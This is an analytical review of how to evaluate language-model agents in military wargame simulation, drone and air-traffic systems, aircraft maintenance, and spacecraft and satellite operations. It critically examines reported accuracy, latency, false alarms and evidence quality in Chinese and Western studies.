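All the systems above ran in simulations or on prepared examples. This is reasonable, since researchers cannot stage a real war as a test. But a simulator is built on its designers' assumptions about what sensors can detect, how quickly people respond and how an enemy behaves. An agent that relies on the same assumptions will do well in the simulator even where they are wrong, because the scoring relies on them too.

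The allocation experiment shows this in miniature. Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks, separate from the language model, to choose tasks that would earn a high reward. In words, the reward is:

reward = 1 ÷ (total distance between posts and tasks) + (total match between abilities and needs) − 5 × (number of tasks nobody chose)

After training, the average reward settled at about 0.6. The networks did learn to earn more under this formula, but the designers wrote it, and it assumes that closer is better and that neglecting one task is always as bad as neglecting another. If some tasks matter far more than others in a real headquarters, the networks would neglect an urgent task as readily as a trivial one, and their score would be no lower. The paper also doesn't give the range of the abilities and needs, so a reader can't work out from the 0.6 how often a task was left over.

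*基于大模型技术的可视化作战实验系统构建*, a 2026 paper in *Command Control & Simulation*, proposes a combat experiment system in which language models, vision models and teams of agents simulate how the combatants interact. If the same base model, or two models trained on much the same text, played both the commander and the enemy, the enemy might tend to do what the commander expected, which a real opponent would try to avoid.

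Errors of this kind can affect training as well as testing. Nouwens expects the PLA to use its simulation technology both to train forces that have never fought and to supply data for an eventual "command brain". A model trained on data from a simulator will learn the simulator's errors, and another test in the same simulator would then score them as correct.

The goal of a simulation can also mislead readers. The virtual commander in the Shijiazhuang laboratory had supreme command in large computer wargames, but the South China Morning Post reports that it mirrors a human commander's experience, way of thinking, personality and even flaws. The natural test of such a system is how closely it resembles a real commander, and it could pass by making the same bad decisions. That resemblance is useful in an exercise that needs a realistic commander, but it isn't a reason to take the system's advice.

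Doubts about whether wargame results carry over to combat also apply to older systems. Defense One cites a Taiwanese defence institute on "War Skull", a PLA wargaming system whose second version, launched in 2020, switches between strategies to suit different opponents. Its value in combat remains uncertain, partly because complex scenarios produce behaviour that nobody predicted.

Troops in the Rocket Force brigade that 张 and colleagues visited often felt that the earlier simulated training was like playing a video game, without the tension of a situation where mistakes matter. The brigade now feeds the live positions of real troops and equipment into the simulation, and officers told the newspaper that it feels much closer to combat. The exercise controllers can also surprise the crew, as they did in the drill the reporters watched, when they announced that its first response had failed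 and it had to try something else. Training that feels realistic is good for the troops, but that feeling doesn't show whether the simulated enemy behaves like a real one.

Researchers can reduce the problem without testing the agent in a real war. They can run it in a simulator that another team built, or against human opponents who are free to make foolish or brilliant moves. They can change the simulator's main assumptions and see whether the agent still wins. They can also give it the records of an exercise that took place after its training ended and compare its advice with what the officers knew and did. Wang and colleagues took a step in this direction by using several opponents and maps, though all the games still followed the rules of a wargame.

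Researchers are still developing the evaluation methods. *2026年度开放基金指南* (2026), a September funding guide from the National University of Defense Technology's laboratory for big data and decision-making (大数据与决策国家级重点实验室), invites proposals on 12 topics. One covers using agents to combine data from different fields, together with methods for trustworthy evaluation. Another covers teams of agents that generate plans and make trustworthy decisions together with people. The university had published its battalion staff agent six months before the guide.

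## How to judge agents for aircraft, drones and air traffic

In aviation, the time available to catch a language model's mistake depends on how directly the model controls the aircraft, so readers should establish that first. Staff officers, by contrast, can hold back a poor draft plan until someone has read it properly.

| Position of the model | What it produces | What comes between its output and an aircraft | What a good test measures |
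| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline modelling | Designs and simulation models | Engineers, with days or months to check | Quality against hand-made work, and the labour saved |
| Mission planning | Routes and tasks | A person who approves the plan, and an autopilot | The share of plans an aircraft could fly safely |
| Advice | Alerts and diagnoses | A controller, pilot or mechanic | Missed errors and false alarms, with working staff |
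| Onboard action | The next waypoint or manoeuvre | A flight controller | Real flights, delays, and behaviour when an answer comes late |

### Offline modelling

Some of this work deals only with geometry. *CST-LLM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, uses a language model to search for formulas that describe a wing's cross-section with fewer numbers. A bad formula wastes an engineer's time, but ordinary airflow calculations should expose it long before anyone builds the wing.

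A Beihang University method has a military purpose, but it is meant for simulated air combat rather than real aircraft. These simulations need software that decides what each aircraft in a formation does, and engineers do much of the work on these behaviour models by hand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An intelligent modeling method for aircraft formation behaviors integrating LLM technology*, give part of that work to a language model. They use two layers of prompts, "system" and "user", to have the model turn a description in words into a state machine, which lists the situations an aircraft can be in and the rules for moving between them. A search then matches each state to the most similar node in a library of behaviour trees, the branching checklists that some wargame agents also use.

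The result is ordinary software that can run without the language model, and an engineer can read and correct it. This makes the model's mistakes much easier to catch than in a system that asks the model what to do next during a flight.

Liu and colleagues built models of typical formation behaviour, ran them in simulated engagements and concluded that the method supports fast modelling. Their abstract does not report the time saved, an error rate or a comparison with hand-built models. The most useful numbers to look for in the full text are how often someone had to repair the state machine and how often the search chose the wrong node. A search for the closest match returns a result even when the library contains nothing suitable, unless its designers set a minimum similarity.

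The reference list includes documentation for DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and two Chinese cloud platforms, along with several text-matching models. The team may have compared them, which would be useful to know because a method that works with only one model is fragile. The paper appeared online less than eight weeks after submission, so its account of the team's work is probably fairly current.

### Mission planning

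In mission planning, the model's output reaches an aircraft as a plan, which a person or a program can check first. An early Chinese example is *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (2024), by Shi, Li and colleagues from Beihang and AVIC's aircraft manufacturing company in Chengdu. They proposed using a language model to help a pilot command several drones, because controlling them adds too much to the pilot's workload.

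AVIC also has a design institute in Chengdu, which is easy to confuse with the manufacturer. One of the institute's researchers co-wrote a seven-author review led by Northwestern Polytechnical University, *Intelligent UAVs Empowered by Large Foundation Models* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The review covers how language and vision models could change a drone's perception, planning, control and interaction with people. It looks at four kinds of task: following directions, searching for objects, delivering goods and coordinating swarms. It also compares how well different designs suit drones, which move fast and can carry little computing power, and lists safety, engineering and onboard computing among the core challenges.

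The review is a good guide to the field, but it doesn't show that the institute has built such a drone. The journal's site and SciOpen list the review under different English titles but with the same DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, so anyone counting papers can use the DOI to avoid counting it twice.

*Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) describes an American design in which a language model planner converts an operator's words into structured calls to existing autopilot software, under human supervision. A structured call has a fixed form, so ordinary software can reject one that lacks an altitude or contains a point outside the permitted area, but it can't check whether a valid point is the one the operator meant.

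*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) takes a similar approach, with functions such as "take off" and "fly to this point". The paper reports scored trials with 22 models, counting two settings of one model separately, and six models flew real quadcopters. The server can also store a whole mission, so a flight continues if the link to the model fails. In a demonstration, the script that started a 38-minute flight lost its connection, but the flight still finished. This is a valuable safety feature, but no language model took part, so the demonstration tested only the server.

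Deciding which drone should do which task is an old problem with good conventional solutions, so a language model is only worth adding if it beats them. *A2C-LLM* (2026), from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, combines a language model with actor-critic learning, in which one part of a program proposes actions and another part scores them. A fair test would compare a system of this kind with an optimiser, which calculates the best assignment it can find, and with the same learning method without the language model. The tests should also include more drones than were used in training, because a method that performs best with five drones may fail with 50.

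Another option is to use the language model only to train smaller networks. Pokharel and Bulut, at Virginia Commonwealth University, consider language models too slow, costly and dependent on outside computers for real-time use on a drone. They use a language model to produce examples of good coordination for drones that must cover an area together, then distil those examples into small neural networks that run quickly. These networks are easier to test than the language model, but they may fail in situations that the examples didn't cover.

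### Checking what pilots read back

Air traffic controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots repeat them so that the controller can catch a mishearing. This repetition is called a readback. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Beihang, describe a system that compares each readback with the instruction. It works in four steps:

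1. A small classifier with 97 million weights gives a first label: correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard. If the exchange is too unlike its training examples, it labels it unknown.
2. A search finds past exchanges with similar instructions and picks a varied set of readbacks from them.
3. A Qwen3 model, with its weights unchanged, receives the first label and these examples. It works out what each speaker meant, extracts values such as altitude and heading, and then gives a final label and an explanation.
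4. If the readback is faulty, fixed rules produce a corrected one by moving the aircraft's call sign to the end of the controller's instruction.

The data come from real radio traffic that trained controllers transcribed at several Chinese airports and airspace sectors. Bad readbacks are too rare to collect in large numbers, so the researchers made them by altering good ones, for example by changing a safety-critical value or deleting a required element. The training set has 2,456 exchanges and the test set has 1,140.

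| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Hand-written matching rules | 25.61% |
| Qwen3-14B with detailed instructions only | 42.63% |
| Small classifier alone | 87.02% |
| Full system with Qwen3-4B | 88.07% |
| Full system with Qwen3-14B | 91.05% |

The small classifier accounts for most of the system's accuracy. Adding the larger language model raises overall accuracy by four points and helps most with incorrect readbacks, the most dangerous class, where accuracy rises from 72.39% to 91.05%. But the version that Deng and colleagues propose for timely alerts uses the smaller Qwen3-4B, which adds only about one point, or 12 exchanges in the test set. A controller might still value its explanations.

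The smaller version takes 3.17 seconds on average. Deng and colleagues compare this with the one to three seconds before a pilot reads back an instruction and the average of 4.7 seconds before the aircraft responds. They correctly conclude that an alarm could arrive before the aircraft has fully responded, but the check can't finish until it has the readback. Only about 1.5 seconds would then remain for the controller to notice the alarm, understand it and speak. Speech recognition would use some of that time.

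Two other results need careful reading. The abstract gives a correction rate of 96.63% for anomalous readbacks, or 488 of 505. The 488 include 269 corrections of "incorrect" readbacks, but the test set contains only 268. The percentage therefore probably refers to the readbacks that the system flagged, not to all the bad ones. In the table for high-risk messages, recall equals accuracy in all seven rows. This happens when software averages recall over all classes, weighted by class size. Recall averaged this way is not the share of bad readbacks caught.

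False alarms are the bigger worry, because fewer than half of the exchanges in the test set are correct readbacks. Suppose instead that one readback in 100 is wrong, and a system catches 91% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 readbacks, it would raise 91 true alarms and 495 false ones. Controllers who see five false alarms for every true one may start to ignore every alarm. These rates are illustrative, but a paper should report enough information for readers to do the same calculation with its own rates.

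Speech recognition adds further errors. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026), from a Hong Kong research centre, describes a speech model trained on public recordings of air traffic radio. The model identified the speaker's role correctly 96.60% of the time and had a word error rate of 16.70%, or about one error for every six words. If errors were independent, only about 16% of ten-word messages would be free of them. Real errors cluster, and many affect harmless words, so the share of usable messages could be much higher. The paper also proposes extracting call signs, commands and values to check readbacks automatically. For this, the error rate on numbers and call signs matters more than the rate on all words.

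In an example from Deng's team, the controller addresses flight 7566, and the transcript has the pilot answering as "75". The researchers think speech recognition probably cut the number short, but they still count "incorrect readback" as the right answer. If they are right about the cause, a system that gave this answer in a control room would report a software fault as the pilot's mistake.

Some errors are also more harmful than others. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) has models grade each faulty readback as a high, critical or extreme risk and name the affected item, such as the altitude or runway. This is a better way to judge a safety tool than plain accuracy, which counts a missed altitude error and a misjudged odd phrase as equally bad.

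### Western comparisons for air traffic

Deng and colleagues report that HAAWAII, a European project on the same task, detected mismatches between instructions and readbacks at operational scale in Icelandic en-route traffic. The project also had to balance catching more errors against keeping false alarms tolerable, a problem that is often hard to see in a test set full of constructed errors. Deng's team leaves trials in a live control environment to future work, so HAAWAII provides stronger evidence about use, while SCOPE provides stronger evidence about what a language model can add.

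British researchers have gone further in involving staff, though their agents contain no language model. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the basic course that NATS, a British air traffic company, gives to new controllers. Its two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated aircraft through fictional airspace. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient routes.

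Each agent took three half-hour test exercises that the researchers had held back. NATS instructors watched and wrote reports, and a certified assessor then graded each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In January 2025, Falcon passed only on coordination with neighbouring airspace, and Hawk failed every skill. By August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination but still failed on safety.

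In explaining the safety grades, the assessor noted that Hawk had kept its aircraft apart throughout, but had given one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times. Trainees learn to give instructions that stay safe even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late, but Hawk had sometimes relied on things going as predicted. A test that counted only losses of separation would have given Hawk full marks despite these errors.

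The researchers also checked how well the graders agreed. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They were no less consistent when marking agents than when marking trainees, but the correlation is low enough that one instructor's opinion should carry little weight.

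In the British test, the agents send their instructions directly to the simulator instead of by radio, so a reader can't rank it against SCOPE. But its method of hidden exercises, independent graders and written reasons would work as well for a language model as it does for Hawk. Carvell and colleagues write that no system in use automates controllers' decisions.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) reports that researchers who use language models in air traffic mostly keep them away from direct control. In some designs, a conventional program calculates ways to resolve a conflict, and the language model can only filter or rank them. This limit is sensible because, if every option is safe, a poor choice wastes fuel or time but still keeps the aircraft safely apart. The study itself trains models to make tactical decisions for small drones, which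 gives them more control and therefore requires stronger evidence.

### Maintenance and fault diagnosis

Mechanics usually have more time than controllers, but an error can stay hidden in an aircraft until a later flight. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese benchmark for civil aircraft maintenance that draws on textbooks, exam questions, fault manuals and real troubleshooting cases. Its largest part has 7,969 multiple-choice questions, most of them on 12 sets of material about particular aircraft.

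The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, answered 68.87% of the aircraft questions correctly. It scored 82.45% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320 but only 54.39% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model knows a particular operator's fleet. The models date from September 2024 to July 2025, so the scores are also a poor guide to what the newest models can do, though the questions are still useful for testing them.

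Some of the other scores mean less than they seem to:

- For matching faults to manual entries, the researchers made three wrong pairs for each right one. A program that always answered "no match" would be right 75% of the time. If the language models faced the whole set, eight of the 13 did worse than that.
- For translation, they counted any answer with a BLEU score above 0.05 as correct. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is a very low pass mark.
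- For reasoning about faults, there are only 50 cases. The best score was 58%. If that means 29 cases out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 71%. The main text says people graded these answers, but an appendix includes instructions for GPT-4o to do it.

The fault cases are still the most valuable part, because they show what diagnosis is like. In one, a crew reported weather on the radar in clear skies. Mechanics replaced the control panel and the transceiver, then found burn marks and replaced the antenna and its drive unit, but the fault returned. Nine days after the first report, they swapped the transceiver into another aircraft, and the fault moved with it. The benchmark arranges such histories as trees of possible causes, and the model has to give the next branch. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to reason at length before answering did not clearly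 improve their results on the multiple-choice questions, and they suspect that the models lacked the necessary facts.

A safer arrangement uses conventional software to find the fault and a language model to explain it. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a neural network ranks the likely faults from sensor data. DeepSeek then receives that ranking, the unusual readings and a description of how each fault spreads through the aircraft. The model writes a report with a diagnosis, the evidence, the alternatives and a maintenance recommendation.

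A persuasive report could lead mechanics to the wrong fault. The descriptions of how faults spread also come from the same engineering knowledge the researchers used to simulate faults, so the explanations will tend to fit the test cases well. To test the reports fairly, researchers could give mechanics some reports with a wrong diagnosis and count how many the mechanics catch.

The people who test Chinese airliners seem to be in no hurry to adopt large models. *Review of Flight Safety State Assessment Methods Based on Large-scale Time-series Data*, by Yang, Tang and colleagues, covers methods for detecting abnormal flight data, finding early signs of trouble and predicting trends. Two members of the team work for the flight-test company of COMAC, China's state airliner manufacturer. The abstract mentions large models only at the end, as a possible future direction.

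### Running a language model on board

A drone that carries its own language model doesn't depend on a radio link, but it has to lift and power the computer. *General-Purpose Aerial Intelligent Agents Empowered by Large Language Models* (Zhao and Lin, 2025) describes a six-rotor prototype weighing 10 to 15 kilograms. Lin works at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The onboard computer runs a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion weights at 5 to 6 tokens a second and draws about 220 watts.

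Before a mission, the DeepSeek model writes a plan, and a human operator accepts it or asks for another. During the mission, a smaller Llama model with 11 billion weights describes what the cameras see. The software combines that description with the drone's position, nearby obstacles, a map of the site and a list of allowed actions. The Llama model then chooses an action and sets waypoints, which a conventional flight controller turns into commands. The operator approves the plan but not each of these actions.

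Zhao and Lin tested the planning stage on four jobs: monitoring sugarcane, inspecting power lines, exploring a mine and watching whales. They print the plans and judge them reasonable but don't score them. They praise the model for stating that a mine has no GPS signal, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. But the same plan calls for a high-precision GPS module in case the signal in the tunnel is weak. A careful operator would notice the contradiction, which is a good reason to have the approval step. For the second stage, they tested how well the model described photographs and left further validation in real flights to future work.

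The delay during flight follows from the token rate:

time = tokens in the plan ÷ tokens per second

distance flown = speed × time

At this rate, a plan of 100 tokens, perhaps 75 English words, takes 17 to 20 seconds to write. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 250 to 300 metres in that time. Delay is a more serious limit than energy, because the computer uses only about one watt-hour to write the plan.

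This is a slight underestimate because the model must also read its prompt. *TypeFly* (2023) models the delay as *aN*<sub>in</sub> + *bN*<sub>out</sub> + *c*, where the two *N*s are the numbers of tokens read and written, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants for a given model and connection. On GPT-4 in March 2024, writing a token took more than 1,000 times as long as reading one, so keeping answers short is the best way to save time. Models that reason before answering write many extra tokens, and every 1,000 extra tokens would add about three minutes on this drone.

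Speed figures depend a great deal on the hardware used. *PhysAI-Bench* (2026), a test of decision-making for drones, lists speeds for 30 models, most of them far too large to run on a drone. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) measures a two-billion-weight model that would fit in the memory of a small drone computer, but its speed test used a data-centre graphics card.

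| Model and hardware | Speed | Time for 100 tokens | Distance at 15 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and Lin's onboard models | 5–6 tokens/s | 17–20 s | 250–300 m |
| Two-billion-weight model on a data-centre card | about 68 tokens/s | 1.5 s | 22 m |
| Slowest remote model in *PhysAI-Bench* | 4 tokens/s | 25 s | 375 m |
| Fastest remote model in *PhysAI-Bench* | 246 tokens/s | 0.4 s | 6 m |

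The remote models also take between 0.19 and 6.11 seconds to respond, though a large model is not always slower. They cannot be used when the link fails, so a team that reports the intelligence of a remote model and the independence of an onboard one is describing two different systems.

### Why a conventional controller keeps the fast loop

A multirotor drone tips over unless a flight controller keeps adjusting its motors, typically hundreds of times a second. At 400 adjustments a second, the controller makes about 8,000 while Zhao and Lin's computer writes one 100-token plan. It makes more than 160 even while the fastest model in the table writes a plan of that length. So designers have the language model decide where to go and what to look for, while conventional software keeps the drone level, tracks its position and avoids obstacles.

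Regular timing matters as much as speed. A flight controller does the same short calculation in each cycle, so engineers can work out in advance how long the calculation will take and how the controller will respond to a gust. The time a language model needs depends on how much text it generates. *α³-Bench* (2026), another drone benchmark, recorded average generation times from 10.6 to 314 seconds per episode, depending on the model.

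A drone flying at 15 metres a second needs about 23 metres to stop if it can slow by five metres a second each second. Fast software that detects a power line 50 metres ahead can therefore stop it in time. If the drone had to wait for a language model's 100-token answer before braking, it would hit the line after about three seconds, before the model had generated half of the answer.

A slow planner also works from old information. By the time it answers, the drone may have flown 300 metres since the picture was taken. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* deals with this by limiting the models' reasoning time. Models commanding several drones had to answer while their previous orders were still valid, which meant within six drone steps. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 took 14 to 21 seconds at medium effort, which was too long, so the researchers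 set them to low effort. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen models took 70 to 240 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover between 1 and 3.6 kilometres.

*VLA-AN* (2025) hides some of the delay by having its small onboard model work out the next actions from the latest camera images while the drone is still carrying out the previous ones. This keeps the drone moving smoothly, but each action is based on a slightly outdated view, so the method works best when little changes between views.

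A weakness of this split is that the fast loop will fly to a wrong waypoint as steadily as to a right one. It can avoid a tree on the way but can't detect that the operator meant a different field. A good paper therefore tests the two parts separately and then together, with some of the language model's answers deliberately late, missing or wrong, and reports what the aircraft does in each case. A multirotor can hover while it waits, if its battery allows. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a safe holding pattern or a route home that doesn't depend on the language model.

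## How to judge agents for spacecraft and satellite operations

Language models could help with spacecraft in the engineering office, in mission control, in the crew cabin and on the satellite itself. In *LLMs Promote Commercial Aerospace Technology Towards Innovation Intelligence*, Li and Chen propose using them to design spacecraft, plan and control missions, diagnose faults and predict how long parts will last. Li works at Beihang University, and Chen is a vice president of an electronics academy in the state-owned space group CASC.

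The article reports no experiment, and the references for some of its boldest proposals have titles about other subjects. It cites a review of deployable space structures for balancing several mission goals at once, and an overview of computer vision for scheduling tasks on board. The article is good evidence of what two well-placed engineers hope for, but it doesn't show that any of their proposals work.

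| Use | Best documented Chinese case | What the model may do | Evidence beyond an announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering on the ground | Li and Chen's proposals | Suggest and improve designs | None |
| Mission control | SpaceHMchat, the power-system assistant | Diagnose faults and advise engineers | Published data and scores from a replica power system |
| Help for astronauts | Wukong, on the Tiangong space station | Answer questions from flight documents | A month of use and comments from the crew |
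| Models on satellites | The Three-Body computing constellation | Process images and other sensor data | Dated trials in orbit, as the builders describe them |

### What orbit makes harder

Li and Chen are more useful on the obstacles, and Chen specialises in radiation-resistant electronics. They write that chips with features smaller than seven nanometres are highly susceptible to radiation. A charged particle can flip a stored bit or cause a surge of current that destroys the chip, and damage also builds up over time. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 128 billion bits. One flipped bit may have no effect, or it may garble the output, which is easy to notice. The worst case is a wrong answer that reads well, so a good paper explains how the satellite detects damaged weights and reloads them.

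Power and heat limit how long a satellite's chip can run. The satellite gets its power from solar panels and batteries, and because there is no air around it, it can lose heat only by radiation. A peak computing speed therefore means little unless the builders also report how long the satellite can sustain it.

Delays in getting data to the ground and growing data volumes are both good reasons to process satellite data on board. A satellite in low orbit is typically in view of a ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. ITHome's *中国成功发射两颗AI卫星* (2026), which relays a state television report, puts the wait for a conventional weather satellite's data at 90 minutes. EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) quotes an estimate that more than 3,000 remote-sensing satellites will be in orbit by 2032, each producing about 0.1 petabytes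 a day.

Some commands also cannot be undone. A satellite cannot recover fuel it has burned, and if it points its antenna the wrong way, it may never receive the correction. Cancelling a photograph is less serious because it loses only that photograph. A reader should look for the most harmful command the model can send, then check whether conventional software could block it.

### Engineering on the ground

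*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that Li and Chen's article lacks. Jain and Linares, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 develop controllers for two simulated manoeuvres, meeting another spacecraft and docking beside one without entering a five-metre zone around it. The language model reads the results so far, changes the settings of a training program, runs it and repeats. This produces a small neural network that flies the spacecraft. The language model works offline and never commands the vehicle.

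The result of a training run depends partly on the random numbers it starts from, so one good run may be luck. Jain and Linares retrained the chosen settings ten times with new random numbers. They accepted the settings only if the average beat that of a fixed set of baseline settings by at least twice the baseline's normal spread between runs. For docking, every retrained controller also had to stay out of the forbidden zone. They scored docking like this, with lower scores being better:

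score = average final distance in metres + 10 × (share of time inside the forbidden zone)

| Measure | Baseline settings, average of ten runs | Best of a random search | Agent's settings, retrained ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rendezvous: average final distance | 4.04 m | 0.635 m | 0.101 m |
| Docking: score | 8.45 | 6.46 | 0.38 |
| Docking: controllers that met all the safety rules | None | 0 of 24 | 10 of 10 |

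Retraining changed the choice of controller. The best single docking run scored 0.33 (lower is better), but ten retrainings with the same settings averaged 0.61. A team that reported only its best run would have picked a less reliable controller.

Much of the perfect safety record is due to conventional software, a filter that checks each thrust command and corrects any that would take the spacecraft into the zone. In the random search, every controller without the filter entered the zone, and none with it did. The agent contributed by keeping the filter on and finding settings that produced a controller able to dock.

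The agent searched only once for each manoeuvre, so nobody knows how often it would do this well. The simulator also used the same simplified equations of motion as the training examples and included no faulty sensors or thrusters. This is still the safest of the arrangements here, because engineers can test the finished controller for months before launch.

### Mission control

SpaceHMchat is still the best Chinese case in mission control, because its builders published their fault recordings and left every command to engineers. The evidence on scheduling and steering satellites is thinner. *Agentic Satellite-Augmented Low-Altitude Economy and Terrestrial Networks* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by the Beijing Institute of Technology, reviews more than 100 studies. It lists satellite control and collision avoidance among the possible tasks for agents, but describes their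 use in such networks as still at an early stage. It also covers image generators and other generative models, so a study listed under satellite control need not involve a language model.

Zhongke Tianta, a company that belongs to a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Xi'an, is moving fault diagnosis into orbit. *China Science Daily*'s *在轨验证“智驾”技术！* (2026) reports that the test satellite Chenguang-1, launched on 24 July 2026, carries a reduced version of the company's Huashan model. The model is meant to monitor the satellite, diagnose faults, write health reports and warn of failures before they happen. The article appeared three days after launch and gives no results.

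The article also describes Huashan's fault handling as 闭环 ("closed-loop"), which could mean that the model acts on its own diagnoses. But the article gives no example of a command the model is allowed to send, and it presents the flight as preparation for developing agents later. Huashan is also supposed to keep training in orbit. If it does, a test score from August may not apply to the model flying in December, so any published result should identify the version.

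### Help for astronauts

Wukong reached Tiangong, China's space station, with a cargo delivery on 15 July 2025. Xinhua's *Tiangong space station taikonauts gain AI support* (2025) describes it as a question-answering system based on a Chinese open-source model, with a knowledge base centred on flight standards. One model runs on the station, and another on the ground does deeper analysis. China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong* says that Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, and China's astronaut training centre built it.

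The day before a spacewalk in August, two astronauts asked Wukong for their work schedule. It gave them a checklist, guidance and links to the relevant files. The links are valuable because the crew can check the answer against the official procedure. Neither account describes Wukong operating the station's equipment, and both describe mission planning as a possible addition. On this evidence, Wukong only gives advice and may not be an agent.

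The published evidence that Wukong helps is one example and some praise. An astronaut called the content "highly comprehensive", but a comprehensive checklist can still contain a wrong step. An employee of the training centre, which helped build Wukong, said the crew's feedback was positive. China in Space repeats a claim that tasks took less time, but gives no times. A better test would use questions with known answers.

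In *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations*, Belo, Guimarães and Soares (2026) describe a test they ran in Portugal. They put 60 questions about European Space Agency missions to Llama 3 8B, a small model that can run on a closed network. It answered 56 correctly when they supplied the right passage mixed with four irrelevant ones, and only 3 without any passages. Because there were only 60 questions, the true rate with passages could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%.

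In at least three of the four failures, the passage contained the answer but did not name the mission. When asked for the size of the ATHENA telescope's solar array, the model replied that the text did not mention ATHENA, although the passage gave the area as 30 square metres. Declining to answer is a fairly safe way to fail. The researchers suggest labelling each passage with its mission. An astronaut's assistant could fail in the same way if a procedure page doesn't name the equipment it covers.

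The 56 correct answers show that the model can read a passage, but they don't show that the system can find it. Belo and colleagues tested the search step separately, on documents about space debris. BM25, an old keyword method, was one of the two most consistent performers, but it had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to select the passages that could count as correct.

### Models running on satellites

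Zhejiang Lab also leads the Three-Body computing constellation, whose first 12 satellites were launched in May 2025. According to EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026), the constellation had ten AI models in orbit after nearly nine months. The two with eight billion weights were for remote sensing and astronomy. *China Youth Daily*'s *三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天* (2026) reports that it had 20 by July 2026.

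The same newspaper reports two trials. On 12 November 2025 the satellites detected a fire in northwest China during routine photography and marked the flames and smoke. On 6 February 2026 three satellites shared the work of finding water bodies under ice and sent the result to the ground. These accounts are better evidence than a launch announcement, because outsiders could check them against other satellite images if the lab published the locations. But one fire is only one example, and a reader would also need to know how many fires the model missed.

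Zhejiang Online's *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (2026) reports that a model on two satellites identifies gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from deep space, with 99% accuracy. It doesn't give the number of bursts or false alarms. The satellites now send down tens of kilobytes a day instead of several hundred megabytes. This saves a lot of radio time, but astronomers can't search the data they no longer receive for bursts the model missed. Sending down a random sample of the rejected data would let them check.

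In January 2026 a Chengdu company, GuoXing Aerospace, announced that it had uploaded Alibaba's Qwen3 language model to its satellites. China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026) reports that the model received questions from the ground and returned answers within two minutes. The article describes 12 satellites launched in May 2025 as the first cluster of GuoXing's own project. They are almost certainly Zhejiang Lab's Three-Body satellites, because China in Space names ADA Space, GuoXing's English name, as the lab's partner. Counting both projects would therefore probably count the same satellites twice.

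GuoXing launched eight more satellites on 14 October 2026, according to 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026). The evidence for these satellites is the best of the group because an outside body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tested them. TMTPost's *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) reports that one satellite trained Qwen3-32B continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds, about half the time a typical low orbit takes. The model's error on its training data fell steadily.

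That model is far too big for an ordinary flight computer, so the test is good evidence that special hardware can run a large model in space. The test doesn't show that the model got better at a useful task. TMTPost also says the tests clarify the gap between nominal computing power and computing power in orbit, but it quotes only the nominal speed.

### From running in orbit to controlling the satellite

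None of these trials shows a language model controlling a satellite. A satellite has a platform (平台), which handles power, pointing and propulsion, and a payload (载荷), such as a camera or a computer. A model can answer questions and sort images on a payload computer that cannot send commands (指令) to the platform.

Zhejiang Lab does claim that an onboard "embodied satellite model" (具身智能卫星模型) controls a satellite launched on the same rocket as Chenguang-1. According to Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026), the model manages the satellite's tasks, commands and health, and plans work for one or several satellites. ITHome adds that people only need to tell the model what they want. In the only example given, the model detects too much cloud in the view, stops the photography and plans another attempt.

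That would count as acting alone, but with very little at stake. A cloud detector and a timetable could do the same job without a language model. The four articles about the satellite don't give the model's type or size, or describe any command it is forbidden to send. All four appeared within a week of launch, and Zhejiang Online calls the flight the model's first trial in orbit. A reader who wants results can search later papers for the model's Chinese name and look for a log of the commands it sent and a count of those engineers had to reverse.

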